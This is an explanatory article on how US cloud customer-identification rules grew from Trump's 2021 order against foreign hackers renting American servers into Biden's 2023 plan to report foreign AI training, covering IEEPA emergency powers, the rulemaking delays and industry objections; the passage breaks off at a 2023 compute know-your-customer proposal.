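# How US Cloud Customer Identification Rules Went from Catching Hackers to Reporting AI Training

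## Cloud rental, customer checks and emergency powers

The US cloud customer identification rules are presidential orders and draft regulations under which American companies that rent out computing power would have to identify their foreign customers. In *Executive Order 13984*, President Trump (2021) told the Commerce Department to write the first of these rules because foreign hackers were renting American servers. In October 2023, President Joe Biden expanded the project to have the same companies report foreigners who train large artificial intelligence (AI) models on rented machines. A single draft rule, the Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), covers both purposes. This section explains how companies rent out servers, what checking a customer involves, and why a president can order such checks without a new law from Congress.

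### Renting a server

Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) means renting processing, storage or networks on which the customer can run software of its choice. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the best-known sellers. The provider owns and maintains the machines, while the customer typically controls what runs on them, from the operating system up. With software as a service, such as webmail, the customer gets a finished program instead. Trump's 2021 order defines IaaS broadly, including free trials, whole machines rented to one customer ("bare-metal" servers) and slices of a machine sold as virtual private servers.

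Cloud providers use software to split one physical computer into several virtual ones, each of which behaves like a separate machine. Nobody has to touch the hardware to create a virtual server, so it takes only minutes, and deleting the server frees its capacity for another customer. Since providers commonly bill by the hour or even the second, a customer can rent a server in the morning and drop it by the afternoon for very little money. Opening an account is also quick. When the Department of Commerce asked in 2021 what information providers collect beforehand, commenters replied that practice varies but providers usually require an email address and a payment method.

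A provider can sell directly to the customer or to a reseller, who holds an account and sells the capacity to others. The department's draft counts American resellers as providers themselves. A foreign reseller is a non-US person who holds an account with a US provider and resells the service, so the final customer may never deal with the company whose machines it uses.

A foreign hacking group that wants to break into an American power company can open a cloud account under a false name, rent a virtual server in Virginia and attack from there, so that the victim sees traffic from an ordinary American address. An investigator can trace the address to the cloud provider but needs legal process, such as a subpoena, to learn who the customer was. By then the group may have deleted the server, with the evidence on it, and rented another. If the group rented through a foreign reseller, the provider's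 records identify only the reseller, which may not have tracked its customers' identities and may be hard to reach with an American subpoena.

Trump gave much the same account in the 2021 order, and the Department of Commerce later blamed the "temporary registration and ease of replacement" of rented servers. The mechanism is plausible, but the order contains no figures on how often hackers work this way.

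### What a customer check consists of

A know-your-customer (KYC) duty requires a business to identify its customers before or while serving them. Banks have had such duties for decades, and lawyers at Steptoe, a US law firm, compared the 2021 order's requirements to those for banks. A cloud provider's customer identification program (CIP) would be its written procedures for collecting, verifying and keeping customers' details.

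A customer check starts with collecting a name, an address and a means of payment. Anyone can type in a false name, so the business also has to verify these details against something the customer cannot easily invent, such as a passport or an entry in a company register. Common security checks do not establish identity. A code sent to a mobile phone, for example, shows only that the person signing up has the phone. The Department of Commerce's advance notice *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021) therefore asked whether providers could add non-technical vetting, for instance by having a third party vouch for the customer. It also asked about checks on existing accounts, since an account can change hands after the first check.

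The provider then keeps a record of the details, and perhaps a log of when and from which internet addresses the customer connected, so that an investigator can consult them after the server is gone. A KYC duty may also require the business to report information to the government without waiting for a request.

The 2021 order concentrated on identity checks and records, and Biden added a reporting duty in 2023. The difference matters a good deal to customers. Records stay with the company until an investigator has a reason to ask for them, and usually legal paperwork to back the request. A reporting duty requires the company to tell the government about customers whom nobody has accused of anything.

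Checking only foreign customers is complicated because a provider cannot tell from an email address whether a new customer counts as foreign. Under the 2021 order, a "United States person" includes citizens and permanent residents, companies organized under US law and their foreign branches, and anyone physically in the country. A French tourist in Boston therefore counts as a US person, and so does the Paris branch of a Boston company. In its 2021 notice, the Department of Commerce asked whether a duty to verify foreigners would in practice mean verifying everyone.

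### How the emergency statute works

The president's power here comes mainly from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which Congress passed in 1977 to restrain presidential power. Until then, presidents had relied on the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, a wartime law that Congress extended to peacetime emergencies in the 1930s. Congressional committees later found that the country had been in a state of emergency for more than forty years, according to a history written for Congress's research service (Casey, Rennack and Elsea, 2024, *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*). The House committee behind the new act wrote that emergencies are by their nature "rare and brief".

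The United States Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers* sets the conditions for using these powers. The United States must face an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to its national security, foreign policy or economy that comes wholly or in substantial part from abroad. The president must declare a national emergency over that threat, send the declaration to Congress and publish it in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal. The president must also send Congress a report explaining the threat and the intended measures, and further reports every six months.

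With the emergency in place, the president can, among other things, issue orders to investigate, regulate, block or prohibit transactions in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. A separate paragraph, which matters more for cloud customers, lets the president require "any person" to keep full records of such transactions and to provide information about them, in reports or otherwise, before, during or after they take place. Congress excluded some things from these powers, including personal communications that transfer nothing of value and most trade in publications and other informational materials.

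Each order has to serve the declared emergency, because the act bars a president from using these powers "for any other purpose". A new threat needs a new declaration, but a president can take further steps against the same threat by issuing another order under the existing declaration. The act has no test for telling a new threat from a new form of an old one, and much of the later argument about AI training depends on that distinction.

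In February 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that IEEPA does not let a president impose tariffs. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026), the majority read the word "regulate" alongside the eight other verbs in the same clause. None of them involves raising revenue; they cover sanctions on foreigners and control over domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce. Requiring American cloud companies to keep records about foreign customers looks much closer to that kind of domestic control than a tariff does, and the statute expressly mentions records. The ruling does not settle whether a particular requirement fits a particular emergency.

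An emergency lapses on its anniversary unless, in the 90 days before, the president publishes a notice continuing it and sends the notice to Congress. The president can also end it early, and so can Congress by a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Originally, the two chambers could end an emergency without the president's signature, but a 1983 Supreme Court ruling made such a method unconstitutional.

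Presidents usually renew emergencies declared under IEEPA. Casey and colleagues counted 69 such emergencies by January 2024, with an average length of nearly nine years, and 39 were still in force. The first, which President Jimmy Carter declared over the Iran hostage crisis in 1979, was in its fifth decade. In the study's September 2025 update, Casey counted 77 declarations, with 46 still in force. Some experts cited in the 2024 version regard the yearly review as a formality, which is a reasonable view given these numbers.

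### The emergency over foreign hacking

Obama (2015) declared the emergency behind the cloud rules on 1 April 2015, in *Executive Order 13694*. He found that hacking from abroad had become an unusual and extraordinary threat, and used the emergency to freeze assets. The Treasury could name a person responsible for serious harm, such as an attack on a power grid's computers or the theft of trade secrets for gain. American banks and companies then had to block that person's property and stop dealing with them. Obama required no advance warning, reasoning that the targets could move their money instantly.

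The Treasury cannot freeze the bank account of someone it has not identified, and hackers who use rented servers are difficult to identify. Trump's 2021 order therefore put duties on the companies whose servers an unidentified hacker might use. In 2015 the emergency powers were aimed mainly at people whom officials had already tied to hacking, but the 2021 plan extended their reach to every foreign customer of an American cloud provider, nearly all of them presumably innocent.

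No president has declared a new emergency for any of the later steps. In December 2016, Obama amended the asset freeze in *Taking Additional Steps to Address the National Emergency*, citing the use of hacking to undermine democratic institutions. Trump signed the latest renewal on 24 March 2026, extending the emergency for another year. The Federal Register notice, *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026), lists five orders that rest at least partly on the 2015 declaration, including Biden's AI order, with a note that Trump had revoked it.

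### From an order to a binding rule

The 2021 order and the 2023 AI order both instructed the Secretary of Commerce to propose regulations, but neither order itself required cloud companies to check their customers. Steptoe told its clients at the time that the 2021 order would not take effect immediately. A US agency normally goes through two or three stages before it can impose such a requirement.

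A rulemaking may begin with an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, in which the agency mostly asks questions. Agencies can skip this stage, and tend to use it when they know too little about an industry to draft a sensible rule. The Department of Commerce published an advance notice on 24 September 2021 and gave the public until 25 October to reply.

A notice of proposed rulemaking contains the draft text of a rule, the agency's reasons for it and an estimate of its costs, and again invites comments. The cloud rule reached this stage on 29 January 2024, with comments due by 29 April. By then the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that also runs export controls, was handling the rule.

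A provider that ignores a proposed rule breaks no law, and the agency can still change, shelve or withdraw the proposal. Providers must comply only once the agency has published a final rule, with its answers to the comments, and the rule's effective date has arrived. Violating a rule issued under IEEPA can then bring a civil penalty of $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and individuals who violate it willfully can face up to 20 years in prison.

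### Function creep and the instruments to come

Function creep is the gradual use of a system or its data for purposes beyond the original ones. One possible example is a customer register that a government orders for tracing hackers and then also uses to learn who is training AI models.

The main instruments, in order of date, are these:

- 1 April 2015: Executive Order 13694. Obama declares the emergency over foreign hacking and freezes hackers' assets.
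- 19 January 2021: Executive Order 13984, "the 2021 order". Trump tells the Commerce Department to propose identity checks on foreign cloud customers.
- 24 September 2021: the Commerce Department publishes its advance notice.
- 30 October 2023: Executive Order 14110, "the 2023 AI order". Biden adds reports on foreigners who train large AI models.
- 29 January 2024: "the 2024 proposed rule". The Commerce Department publishes one draft to carry out both orders.
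- 20 January 2025: Executive Order 14148. Trump revokes the 2023 AI order.
- 2025 and 2026: customer checks appear in US export controls on advanced chips.

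## The 2021 order against hackers renting US servers

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021, his last full day in office. In its opening paragraph, he said foreign hackers were renting American servers to steal intellectual property and sensitive data and to target critical infrastructure, then abandoning the servers before investigators could catch up. Besides identity checks and records, he wanted the Commerce Department to be able to cut some foreigners off from American servers, and he wanted providers to share more information about abuse.

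TechRadar's *Trump looks to block foreign actors from US cloud computing services* reported that the order had been in development for two years. A senior official described people who rent thousands of pieces of American infrastructure and resell them to others who abuse them. A Reuters story in Malay Mail, *Trump seeks to curb foreign cyber meddling on last day in office* (2021), presented the order as following the SolarWinds campaign, in which hackers got into federal networks through a software company's product. Investigators discovered that campaign only in December 2020, so if the two-year figure is right, SolarWinds may have hastened the order but cannot have been the original reason for it.

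### Two intrusions from rented servers

*United States of America v. Viktor Borisovich Netyksho* (2018), a grand jury indictment from the District of Columbia, charged twelve officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, over hacking during the 2016 US election. Prosecutors alleged that the officers planted malware on at least ten computers at a Democratic Party campaign committee, and that the malware sent keystrokes and screenshots to a server they had leased in Arizona. The officers also allegedly moved gigabytes of stolen party files to a leased machine in Illinois. On 20 June 2016, they allegedly deleted logs from the Arizona server, including its login history.

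The officers paid mostly in bitcoin and used hundreds of email accounts and many invented names. They gave some sellers addresses such as "usa Denver AZ", which even a cursory check would have caught. Other details fit Trump's account less well. The officers used the Arizona server for about two months instead of quickly moving to another, and they also leased a server in Malaysia. The false addresses quoted in the indictment were American, so a provider that checked only customers who said they were foreign would have let the officers through.

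In the SolarWinds campaign, hackers slipped a back door into updates of Orion, a program for managing computer networks, and up to 18,000 customers downloaded it during 2020. According to *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies* (2020), an alert from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the hackers sent most of their communications through virtual private servers, often with internet addresses in the victim's own country, to blend in with legitimate traffic. The security company FireEye, which discovered the campaign after a break-in on its own network, described the same pattern in a report now on the Google Cloud website. The US government later attributed the campaign to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

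Five weeks after Trump signed the order, the Senate Intelligence Committee held its *Hearing on the Hack of U.S. Networks by a Foreign Adversary* (2021). Senator Martin Heinrich asked whether the hackers had launched the attack from the United States because the National Security Agency (NSA) is not allowed to monitor domestic networks. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, replied that nobody could know exactly what the hackers thought, but that they had evidently worked out that an attack from an American data center was less likely to be detected. The other three witnesses agreed. Amazon Web Services had declined to send a witness. It hosted most of the secondary servers that the hackers used to control their malware, according to Senator Richard Burr in CRN's *U.S. Senators*.

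General Paul Nakasone, the NSA's director, described the same tactic to senators in March 2021. He said foreign hackers can quickly sign up with an American internet provider, do their work and leave before anyone can issue a warrant, according to CyberScoop's *US lacks visibility into digital espionage at home, NSA boss says*. Breaking Defense's *Nakasone Warns Adversaries Hack Unseen in US* (2021) quotes him calling this a "blind spot".

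The testimony supports Trump's explanation of why hackers rent American servers. But the SolarWinds hackers first got into their victims' networks through the corrupted update or, in other cases, by guessing passwords, not through the rented servers. Checking customers' identities would not have closed either route, though it might have helped investigators find out who was behind a server or persuaded the hackers to rent elsewhere. In Route Fifty's *Trump’s last-day order clamps down on foreign access to US-based IaaS* (2021), Dmitri Alperovitch, a founder of the security firm CrowdStrike, argued that such requirements could help by pushing hackers offshore, where US agencies can track them more easily. He also warned that checks could be expensive for small providers and drive away foreign business.

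### What officials cited

Neither the order nor Trump's letter to Congress about it names a particular intrusion, but National Security Adviser Robert O'Brien did in a White House statement. He called foreigners' anonymous use of American IaaS a longstanding "loophole" and said abuse of these services had played a role in "every cyber incident during the last four years", including the break-ins at FireEye and SolarWinds. Nextgov's *Trump Orders U.S. Cloud Providers to Log Foreign Users* (2021) repeated the claim without examining it.

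O'Brien can hardly have meant this literally. FireEye's chief executive, Kevin Mandia, told the senators that his company alone had responded to more than 1,000 breaches in 2020. O'Brien's two examples were also part of the same campaign, since the hackers reached FireEye through SolarWinds software. He did not mention the GRU indictment, which had been public since 2018 and lists the locations of leased servers.

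SolarWinds is still a fair example of the problem. Another came in March 2021, when Microsoft reported that Hafnium, a Chinese hacking group, operated mainly from leased virtual private servers in the United States. These cases show that several capable state hacking groups rented American servers, but not how often less capable hackers did so or what share of foreign customers were hackers.

### Identity checks and records

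Section 1 of the order gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days, until 18 July 2021, to propose rules for verifying foreign customers. The rules had to set minimum standards for opening or maintaining an account. They also had to specify the documents and procedures for checking anyone who leases or sub-leases a server. A reseller's customer is in effect a sub-lessee, so the checks were meant to cover the person using the server as well as the reseller.

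For each foreign customer, a provider would have to keep at least the following:

- name, national identification number and address
- means and source of payment, including card and account numbers, transaction identifiers and cryptocurrency wallet addresses
- email address and telephone details
- the internet addresses from which the customer used or administered the account, with the date and time of each occasion

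The last item would require providers to go beyond a check at sign-up and log a customer's visits for as long as the account stayed open, ostensibly to verify that the same person still controlled it. Trump did not specify how long providers should keep any of these records.

Payment and connection records can be useful even when a customer uses a false name, because they may link accounts that otherwise look unrelated. According to the GRU indictment, for example, the officers used one pool of bitcoin to buy access to a private network and to lease the Malaysian server that hosted a website for stolen emails. They later used the same private network to log in to the Twitter account of a supposedly independent hacker. One provider's records would seldom reveal this much, but investigators could combine them with records from other companies.

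These records would also be sensitive, and the order does little to protect them beyond requiring providers to store them securely and limit third-party access. Baker McKenzie (2021), a law firm, noted that Trump had not addressed customers' privacy or the extra liability that companies might take on by storing financial details. Lawyers at another firm, Wiley, warned in *A Final Trump EO Would Regulate Cloud, Software and Remote Computing Services* (2021) that the record-keeping duties, depending on the drafting, could become the internet equivalent of the law that makes telephone companies build in a capacity for wiretaps. That seems a stretch, because a wiretap captures what people say, and Trump's list contains nothing about what customers store or run on their servers. The logs of times and places would still reveal a good deal about a customer's habits.

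Trump also required the Secretary to consider the types of account, how customers open them and what identifying information is available. The rules were to avoid an "undue burden" on providers. The Secretary could exempt a provider, a type of account or a particular customer, after consulting the Secretaries of Defense and Homeland Security, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence. For example, the Secretary could exempt a provider whose good security practices deterred abuse in other ways.

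In principle, a company that was good at keeping hackers out could avoid checking passports. This makes much more sense if the government's aim is to prevent hacking than if it is to compile a complete register of foreign cloud customers.

### Special measures against countries and people

Section 2 of the order let the Secretary of Commerce take "special measures" to ban or restrict foreigners' cloud accounts. The Secretary could use these measures against an entire foreign jurisdiction or a particular foreign person. In either case, the Secretary had to consult the Secretaries of State, the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence, and had to find "reasonable grounds" for believing that the jurisdiction or person met the order's test.

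The test for a jurisdiction was whether it had "any significant number" of foreign persons who either offered American IaaS that hackers used or obtained it directly for hacking. Trump did not say what number would be significant. The Secretary had to consider how much hacking came from the jurisdiction and whether hackers had obtained American services there, including through resellers. The Secretary also had to consider how much help American investigators had received in getting information, including whether the country had a mutual legal assistance treaty with the United States.

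To impose a special measure on an individual or company, the Secretary had to find an established "pattern of conduct". A reseller that had unknowingly served one hacker would presumably not meet this test. The Secretary also had to consider how much people used the reseller's services for legitimate business and whether a lesser step would be enough.

After making a finding, the Secretary could forbid an account or attach conditions to it. Before choosing a measure, the Secretary had to consider the cost and any competitive disadvantage to American providers, the harm to legitimate business, and the effects on national security, law enforcement investigations and foreign policy.

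A measure against a jurisdiction could apply to any foreign person located there. A small company with no connection to hacking could lose its American servers because too many others there were hackers. Such a measure is much less selective than the 2015 asset freeze, which required officials to name each target. Steptoe (2021) compared special measures to a power over foreign banks granted by the USA PATRIOT Act, the 2001 counterterrorism law.

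Trump's order barred the Commerce Secretary from requiring special measures until at least 180 days after issuing final rules on identity checks. The order did not name any countries, but a separate Commerce Department rule on technology supply chains, published the same day, listed China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and the Venezuelan politician Nicolás Maduro as "foreign adversaries". Wilson Sonsini, a US law firm, pointed out this difference.

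### Voluntary information sharing

Section 3 of the order gave the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security 120 days to ask the industry how cloud providers could share more information with one another and with the government. They had 240 days, until 16 September 2021, to send the president a report with recommendations. The report had to cover how foreign hackers use American IaaS, how to detect their accounts, and whether companies needed more legal protection before they would share information.

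The SolarWinds hearing shows why liability might matter. Mandia told the senators that companies were wary of sharing what they knew about attacks because doing so often amounted to public disclosure. He wanted companies to be able to notify the government quickly and in confidence. Smith said Microsoft's contracts with federal agencies prevented it from telling one agency that hackers had broken into another, so its staff had to ask each victim to pass on the news.

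Smith and Mandia both supported a legal duty to notify the government of attacks, with some protection from liability. Section 3 of Trump's order did not require providers to report customers. It sought only recommendations for encouraging voluntary sharing, though Wilson Sonsini thought these might lead to further regulation. The recommendations could also address sharing information about "other threats to national security", which could include much more than hacking.

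### A narrow harm and a broad service

Two definitions largely determine what the order covers. The first, "malicious cyber-enabled activities", means activities that "seek to compromise or impair" the confidentiality, integrity or availability of computer systems, networks or the information on them, unless the activities are authorized by or in accordance with US law. Stealing emails breaches confidentiality, secretly altering a company's records damages their integrity, and flooding a website with traffic until it crashes makes it unavailable. The definition also covers physical equipment controlled by computers, such as a power station.

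The definition covers a narrow category of harm. A foreigner who rents a server to run a fraudulent shop or publish propaganda may do serious damage, but is not engaged in malicious cyber-enabled activity unless the scheme also targets a computer system or its data. Training an AI model would not normally qualify either, however dangerous the finished model might be. But the definition includes attempts and sets no minimum amount of damage, so it covers a teenager trying to break into a school's computer as well as a military unit attacking a power grid.

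The order defines an IaaS product much more broadly, as any computing service on which customers can run their own software, including free trials. It sets no minimum size, price or rental period, so it covers both a student's free virtual server and a hall of machines rented for months. The provider may manage part of the system or only keep it available.

Wiley's lawyers argued that the definition did not clearly exclude finished software and might include cloud-based email, messaging and some social media. The wording does not support this very well, since webmail users cannot normally install an operating system or run other programs on the provider's machines. But Wiley was right that much depended on how the Commerce Department drafted its rules. Even if it excludes finished software, the definition covers nearly all computing power that companies rent out for customers' own software.

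The order also covers services inside and outside the United States. It defines an American IaaS product as one owned by a US person or operated on US territory, so a server in Frankfurt counts if an American company owns it. The duties apply to any US person offering IaaS, anywhere in the world.

### Why the order was easy to reuse

Trump's order does not mention artificial intelligence, machine learning, model training or specialized chips. His administration was aware of AI, since the supply-chain rule published that day covered products "integral to artificial intelligence and machine learning", according to Wilson Sonsini's summary. But that rule dealt with foreign technology entering the United States. In the order, officials did not yet connect AI with foreigners renting American machines.

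The order was nevertheless convenient for President Biden in 2023. It already covered the companies he wanted to regulate, because a developer training a large AI model on rented machines is using processing power to run its own software. Biden did not need a new definition of a cloud provider or a new way of deciding which customers were foreign.

The names, payment trails and connection logs in the customer records would also help an investigator looking into sanctions evasion, fraud or a foreign company's AI research. Finally, the emergency over foreign hacking was still in force, so Biden did not have to declare a new one.

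The order covered small accounts because hackers can work from a cheap virtual server or a free trial, and they could have used small accounts to evade a rule that exempted them. It included payment and connection logs because investigators need them when a name turns out to be false. This breadth is not evidence that anyone planned a wider system in 2021. The records were also insufficient for monitoring AI, since they would show who had rented a machine and when that person had logged in, but not what the machine was computing.

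Trump's 2021 order applied the identity checks only to foreign persons, which protected Americans, at least on paper. But this limit did little to prevent the checks from being reused for AI training, because the officials who worried about training on American clouds were also worried about foreigners.

The limits on third-party access also do little to restrict the government. They allow any lawful access consistent with the order, and a later clause leaves authorized intelligence, military and law enforcement activities unaffected. Outsiders could not freely browse the records, but the order does not reserve them for hacking investigations, so an agency with a valid subpoena could seek them for another purpose. The instruction to avoid undue burdens concerns the cost to providers and does not limit how officials may use the information.

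The 2021 order limited special measures more tightly, requiring each finding to concern the use of American IaaS for malicious cyber-enabled activities. The Commerce Department therefore could not ban a foreign company merely for training an AI model. The identity checks did not include a reporting duty, so Biden had to issue another order before the department could require reports on AI training.

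## Consultation and delay, 2021 to 2023

President Biden's Commerce Department inherited the job of writing the rules for the 2021 order and missed the 18 July 2021 deadline to propose them. According to *DOC Publishes IaaS Cybersecurity ANPRM* (2021), a Chemical Facility Security News blog post, the department sent its first document, an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, to the White House for review on 6 August and got clearance on 13 September. The department published the notice on 24 September. It published the draft rule on 29 January 2024, about 30 months after the deadline.

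### The department's questions

The Department of Commerce asked 15 numbered questions, many in several parts, and did not mention AI. It mostly asked what providers already collected, what further checks would cost them, and how it should handle exemptions and special measures.

In one question, the department conceded that foreign hackers can often obtain fake names, government documents and other identification records. It asked whether the rules should therefore focus more on checking accounts over time and less on checking customers at sign-up. It also asked whether banks or other businesses had better ways to spot false documents, and how the cloud industry differed from industries already subject to the Treasury's customer rules. Officials clearly had banks in mind as a model, but they had not decided how well it suited cloud companies.

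The department also raised the idea of periodic audits and a "voluntary or required" system for reporting suspicious accounts. Officials were considering reports on customers two years before Biden's AI order, but suspicious or abnormal activity would have triggered these reports, not AI training.

### What commenters wanted

The Department of Commerce received 21 comments. In its 2024 summary, it said that commenters generally supported verifying all prospective customers, and that many wanted the record-keeping duties to cover a broad range of services. Most also worried that compliance would be expensive. Some asked for a risk-based approach, which would let each provider adjust its checks as threats changed. Many hoped the department would publish best practices and exempt providers that followed them, while others thought exemptions would defeat the order's purpose.

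One supporter was the International Center for Law & Economics, a research group. Its *Comments on the Advanced Notice Of Proposed Rulemaking* argued that providers may not bear the full social cost of offering anonymous accounts, so they have too little reason to check customers on their own. The group wanted a small set of checks at sign-up and a continuing duty to re-verify customers, with providers free to choose the technology. It also urged the government to consider identity checks on business customers well beyond the foreign users covered by the order.

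Before the department had drafted a rule, the Motion Picture Association was trying to add a second purpose to it. The association, which represents Hollywood studios and had no particular stake in cloud security, wanted the rule to help identify people who run pirate sites. According to TorrentFreak's *MPA Wants Cryptocurrency Exchanges To Help Identify Online Pirates*, it asked the department to cover American customers too and to extend the duties to domain registrars, payment processors, advertising networks and cryptocurrency exchanges. The association counted copyright infringement as malicious cyber activity, but the order's definition does not support this, since copying a film does not in itself compromise anyone's computer.

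The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, and the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, both asked Biden to rescind the order. In ITIF's *Comments to the U.S. Commerce Department on Deterring Malicious Cyber-Enabled Threats* (2021), Daniel Castro saw some merit in providers knowing more about their business customers but thought the practical problems made a requirement unreasonable. Few countries have electronic identity systems that a provider could consult, so staff would have to inspect scanned passports and company registrations from around the world, in many languages. Hackers might then break into the providers to steal the scans. In response to the department's question about Americans, Castro wrote that providers would have to check them too, because otherwise a foreigner could avoid the rule by claiming to be American.

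The opponents' other main concern was Europe. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts what companies may do with personal data. In July 2020, the EU's highest court had struck down Privacy Shield, an arrangement for transferring such data to the United States, because American surveillance practices did not meet EU standards. Officials were negotiating a replacement when the department asked for comments. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *EO 13984, Taking Additional Steps to Address the National Emergency* (2021) warned that collecting foreigners' identity numbers could disrupt these talks and help European governments that wanted to keep American cloud companies out of their markets.

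The International Center for Law & Economics, however, thought providers could check identities without violating the GDPR if the department left them enough flexibility. Many commenters had the opposite complaint, that the GDPR had made it harder for American investigators to find out who had registered a web domain. The European Commission approved a replacement for Privacy Shield in July 2023, before the department had proposed its rule, so the talks never tested the Chamber's prediction.

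### Biden adopts the order

Biden did not rescind Trump's order. In March 2023, the White House's *National Cybersecurity Strategy* (2023) promised to prioritize a risk-based approach to security among cloud providers, partly by carrying out the order. Officials wrote that this would make it harder for adversaries to abuse American infrastructure "while safeguarding individual privacy", but they did not explain how they would reconcile the two aims.

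The Record's *Tech industry leaders and White House clash over plan for improved cloud* reported that cloud companies had lobbied against this commitment. Mark Montgomery, former executive director of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress set up to study cyber defense, told the outlet that senior officials kept the language on customer checks despite relentless pressure.

The strategy also described the problem more broadly than Trump had. Its passage on American infrastructure covers domain registrars and email providers as well as cloud companies, and lists "malign influence operations" among the abuses. The 2021 order's definition does not cover propaganda by itself, and the strategy did not change the order. The passage does not mention AI training.

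In July, the White House's *National Cybersecurity Strategy Implementation Plan* (2023) set a new deadline of 30 September 2023, the end of the fiscal year, for the Commerce Department to publish a proposed rule. The proposal was to include a way of deciding which providers did enough against abuse to earn an exemption.

### Whether identity checks would deter hackers

In December 2022, the White House asked the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC), a group of technology and telecommunications executives, to study how foreign hackers abuse American infrastructure. It wanted recommendations that would preserve a voluntary model led by companies. Stephen Schmidt of Amazon and Hock Tan of Broadcom led the work. NSTAC's *Addressing the Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure by Foreign Malicious Actors* (2023) concluded that the identity checks in the 2021 order were "unlikely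 to decrease" such abuse.

Several experts told the committee that the hackers who most worry investigators, such as state-backed groups, are also the best able to get around a check. A foreign hacker can connect through an American internet address and give an American street address and phone number. If only foreigners face extra checks, hackers have even more reason to pose as Americans. They can also use stolen identities or credit cards, or break into a legitimate customer's account. Castro had also mentioned shell companies and the purchase of accounts that have already passed a check. Some experts thought the rule would enlarge the market for identity fraud, since hackers would need more convincing identities. They also pointed out that the abuser is often a foreign reseller's customer.

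Some evidence supports all this. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Trust & Safety in Cloud Services* describes a "robust criminal market" for stolen cloud credentials, many of them for dormant accounts. The Motion Picture Association said pirate site operators almost always misrepresent their identity to providers. The Russian officers indicted in 2018 gave sellers invented American addresses.

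The stolen credentials are the most persuasive evidence that hackers could evade identity checks at sign-up, because a hacker who takes over an existing account never faces such a check, however strict it is. The false names are weaker evidence. They mostly show what hackers do when nobody looks closely, and someone who enters an invented address would not necessarily be able to produce a matching passport.

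Identity checks could be useful without stopping every hacker. Bryson Bort, founder of the security startup SCYTHE, told The Record that checks add a step without solving the whole problem. A convincing false identity takes time and money to get, and a group that abandons its servers every few days might need a steady supply of false identities. The International Center for Law & Economics likewise wanted enough information to help investigators in most cases. Some government officials told NSTAC that a common set of records would make threats easier to monitor.

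Someone using a false identity can still leave a trail, as the GRU officers did with their bitcoin payments. This is a better reason to keep payment and connection records than to inspect passports, because a provider could keep those records for every account without knowing whether the name on it was real.

The two sides also disagreed about what would happen if checks drove hackers to providers abroad. Alperovitch had welcomed this prospect in 2021 because American agencies can monitor foreign networks more easily. The experts who briefed the committee worried that hackers would choose providers that refuse to cooperate. The committee accepted that agencies that depend on American legal process could lose access to evidence, while those that collect intelligence abroad might find new opportunities.

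The committee said it had seen no rigorous study of the trade-offs and that the scale of the abuse was poorly understood. One government official admitted having no data on whether identity checks would be useful.

The committee also held identity checks to a stricter standard than the methods its members already used. It praised providers that reject a customer whose mailing address does not match their internet address, or that limit a new customer's computing power until the customer has earned some trust. Capable hackers can evade these measures too, but the committee defended them because they raise hackers' costs. Supporters of identity checks could make the same argument. But the order's checks would also require many innocent people to hand over identity documents, so they need to achieve more to be worthwhile.

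On this evidence, identity checks would probably catch some careless hackers and give investigators more information, but would do much less against a well-funded intelligence service. That weakens O'Brien's defense of the 2021 order, because he had cited the SolarWinds hack, which such a service carried out.

### The committee's advice and the second missed deadline

The committee approved its report unanimously on 26 September 2023. According to the minutes, NSTAC's *Member Conference Call* (2023), Tan told the meeting that identity checks "alone" were not likely to reduce abuse. This was slightly milder than the report's main finding, which lacks that qualification.

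The committee made six recommendations in its report. It wanted the National Cyber Director, a White House official, to develop a strategy based on better data about the abuse, and companies and agencies to form a working group to analyze cases as they happened. It proposed a trial of technologies that let companies share threat information without exposing customers' data. It also called for more intelligence sharing with other countries and an update to a 2015 law that protects companies from liability when they share threat information.

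The remaining recommendation dealt directly with the 2021 order. A task force of officials and companies would agree on best practices for preventing abuse, including how to manage resellers, and the Commerce Department could use them to decide which providers to exempt from identity checks. NSTAC wanted the government to do this and assess the results before the department issued any rules on collecting and keeping customers' data, which meant further delay with no set end date.

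Amazon and other companies on the committee would have had to carry out the checks. They knew the practical difficulties better than anyone, but they also had an interest in the outcome. Their report included the commercial argument that Chinese providers such as Alibaba and Huawei would gain most from an American rule. One company offered more concrete evidence, telling the committee that identity requirements in another country had hurt its business there because customers did not want to hand over the extra information.

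The day after the vote, a senior Biden official told The Record that in most industries "responsible companies understand who their customers are", especially where customers might abuse the service. Montgomery called the report disappointing. Michael Daniel, a cybersecurity official under Obama, said identity rules had cost the financial industry billions of dollars after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and asked whether cloud companies could find malicious accounts more cheaply and with less personal data. But he thought the danger from hackers using American servers might justify the expense.

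Industry opposition probably contributed to the delay. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wrote to the White House budget office about the order on 27 January 2021, eight days after Trump signed it. But the department also faced drafting problems, such as how to tell foreigners from Americans and how to reach a reseller's customers. The public record does not show how much each factor mattered.

The department was still working on its proposal when the 30 September deadline passed. By then, Biden had kept Trump's order for more than two and a half years and made it part of his national strategy, but American cloud providers still had no duty under it to check their customers' identities.

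## How the 2023 AI order attached AI training to the hacking order

By 2023, people who worked on AI policy had become interested in American cloud customers for reasons largely unrelated to hacking. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialized chips working together for weeks, and many developers rent those chips from cloud companies. A government can therefore ask those companies who is training such models.

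### A proposal to check AI developers

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) set out a scheme of this kind in October 2023, the month President Biden signed his AI order. Janet Egan was at the Harvard Kennedy School and Lennart Heim at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group. Microsoft had already called for customer checks on AI developers.

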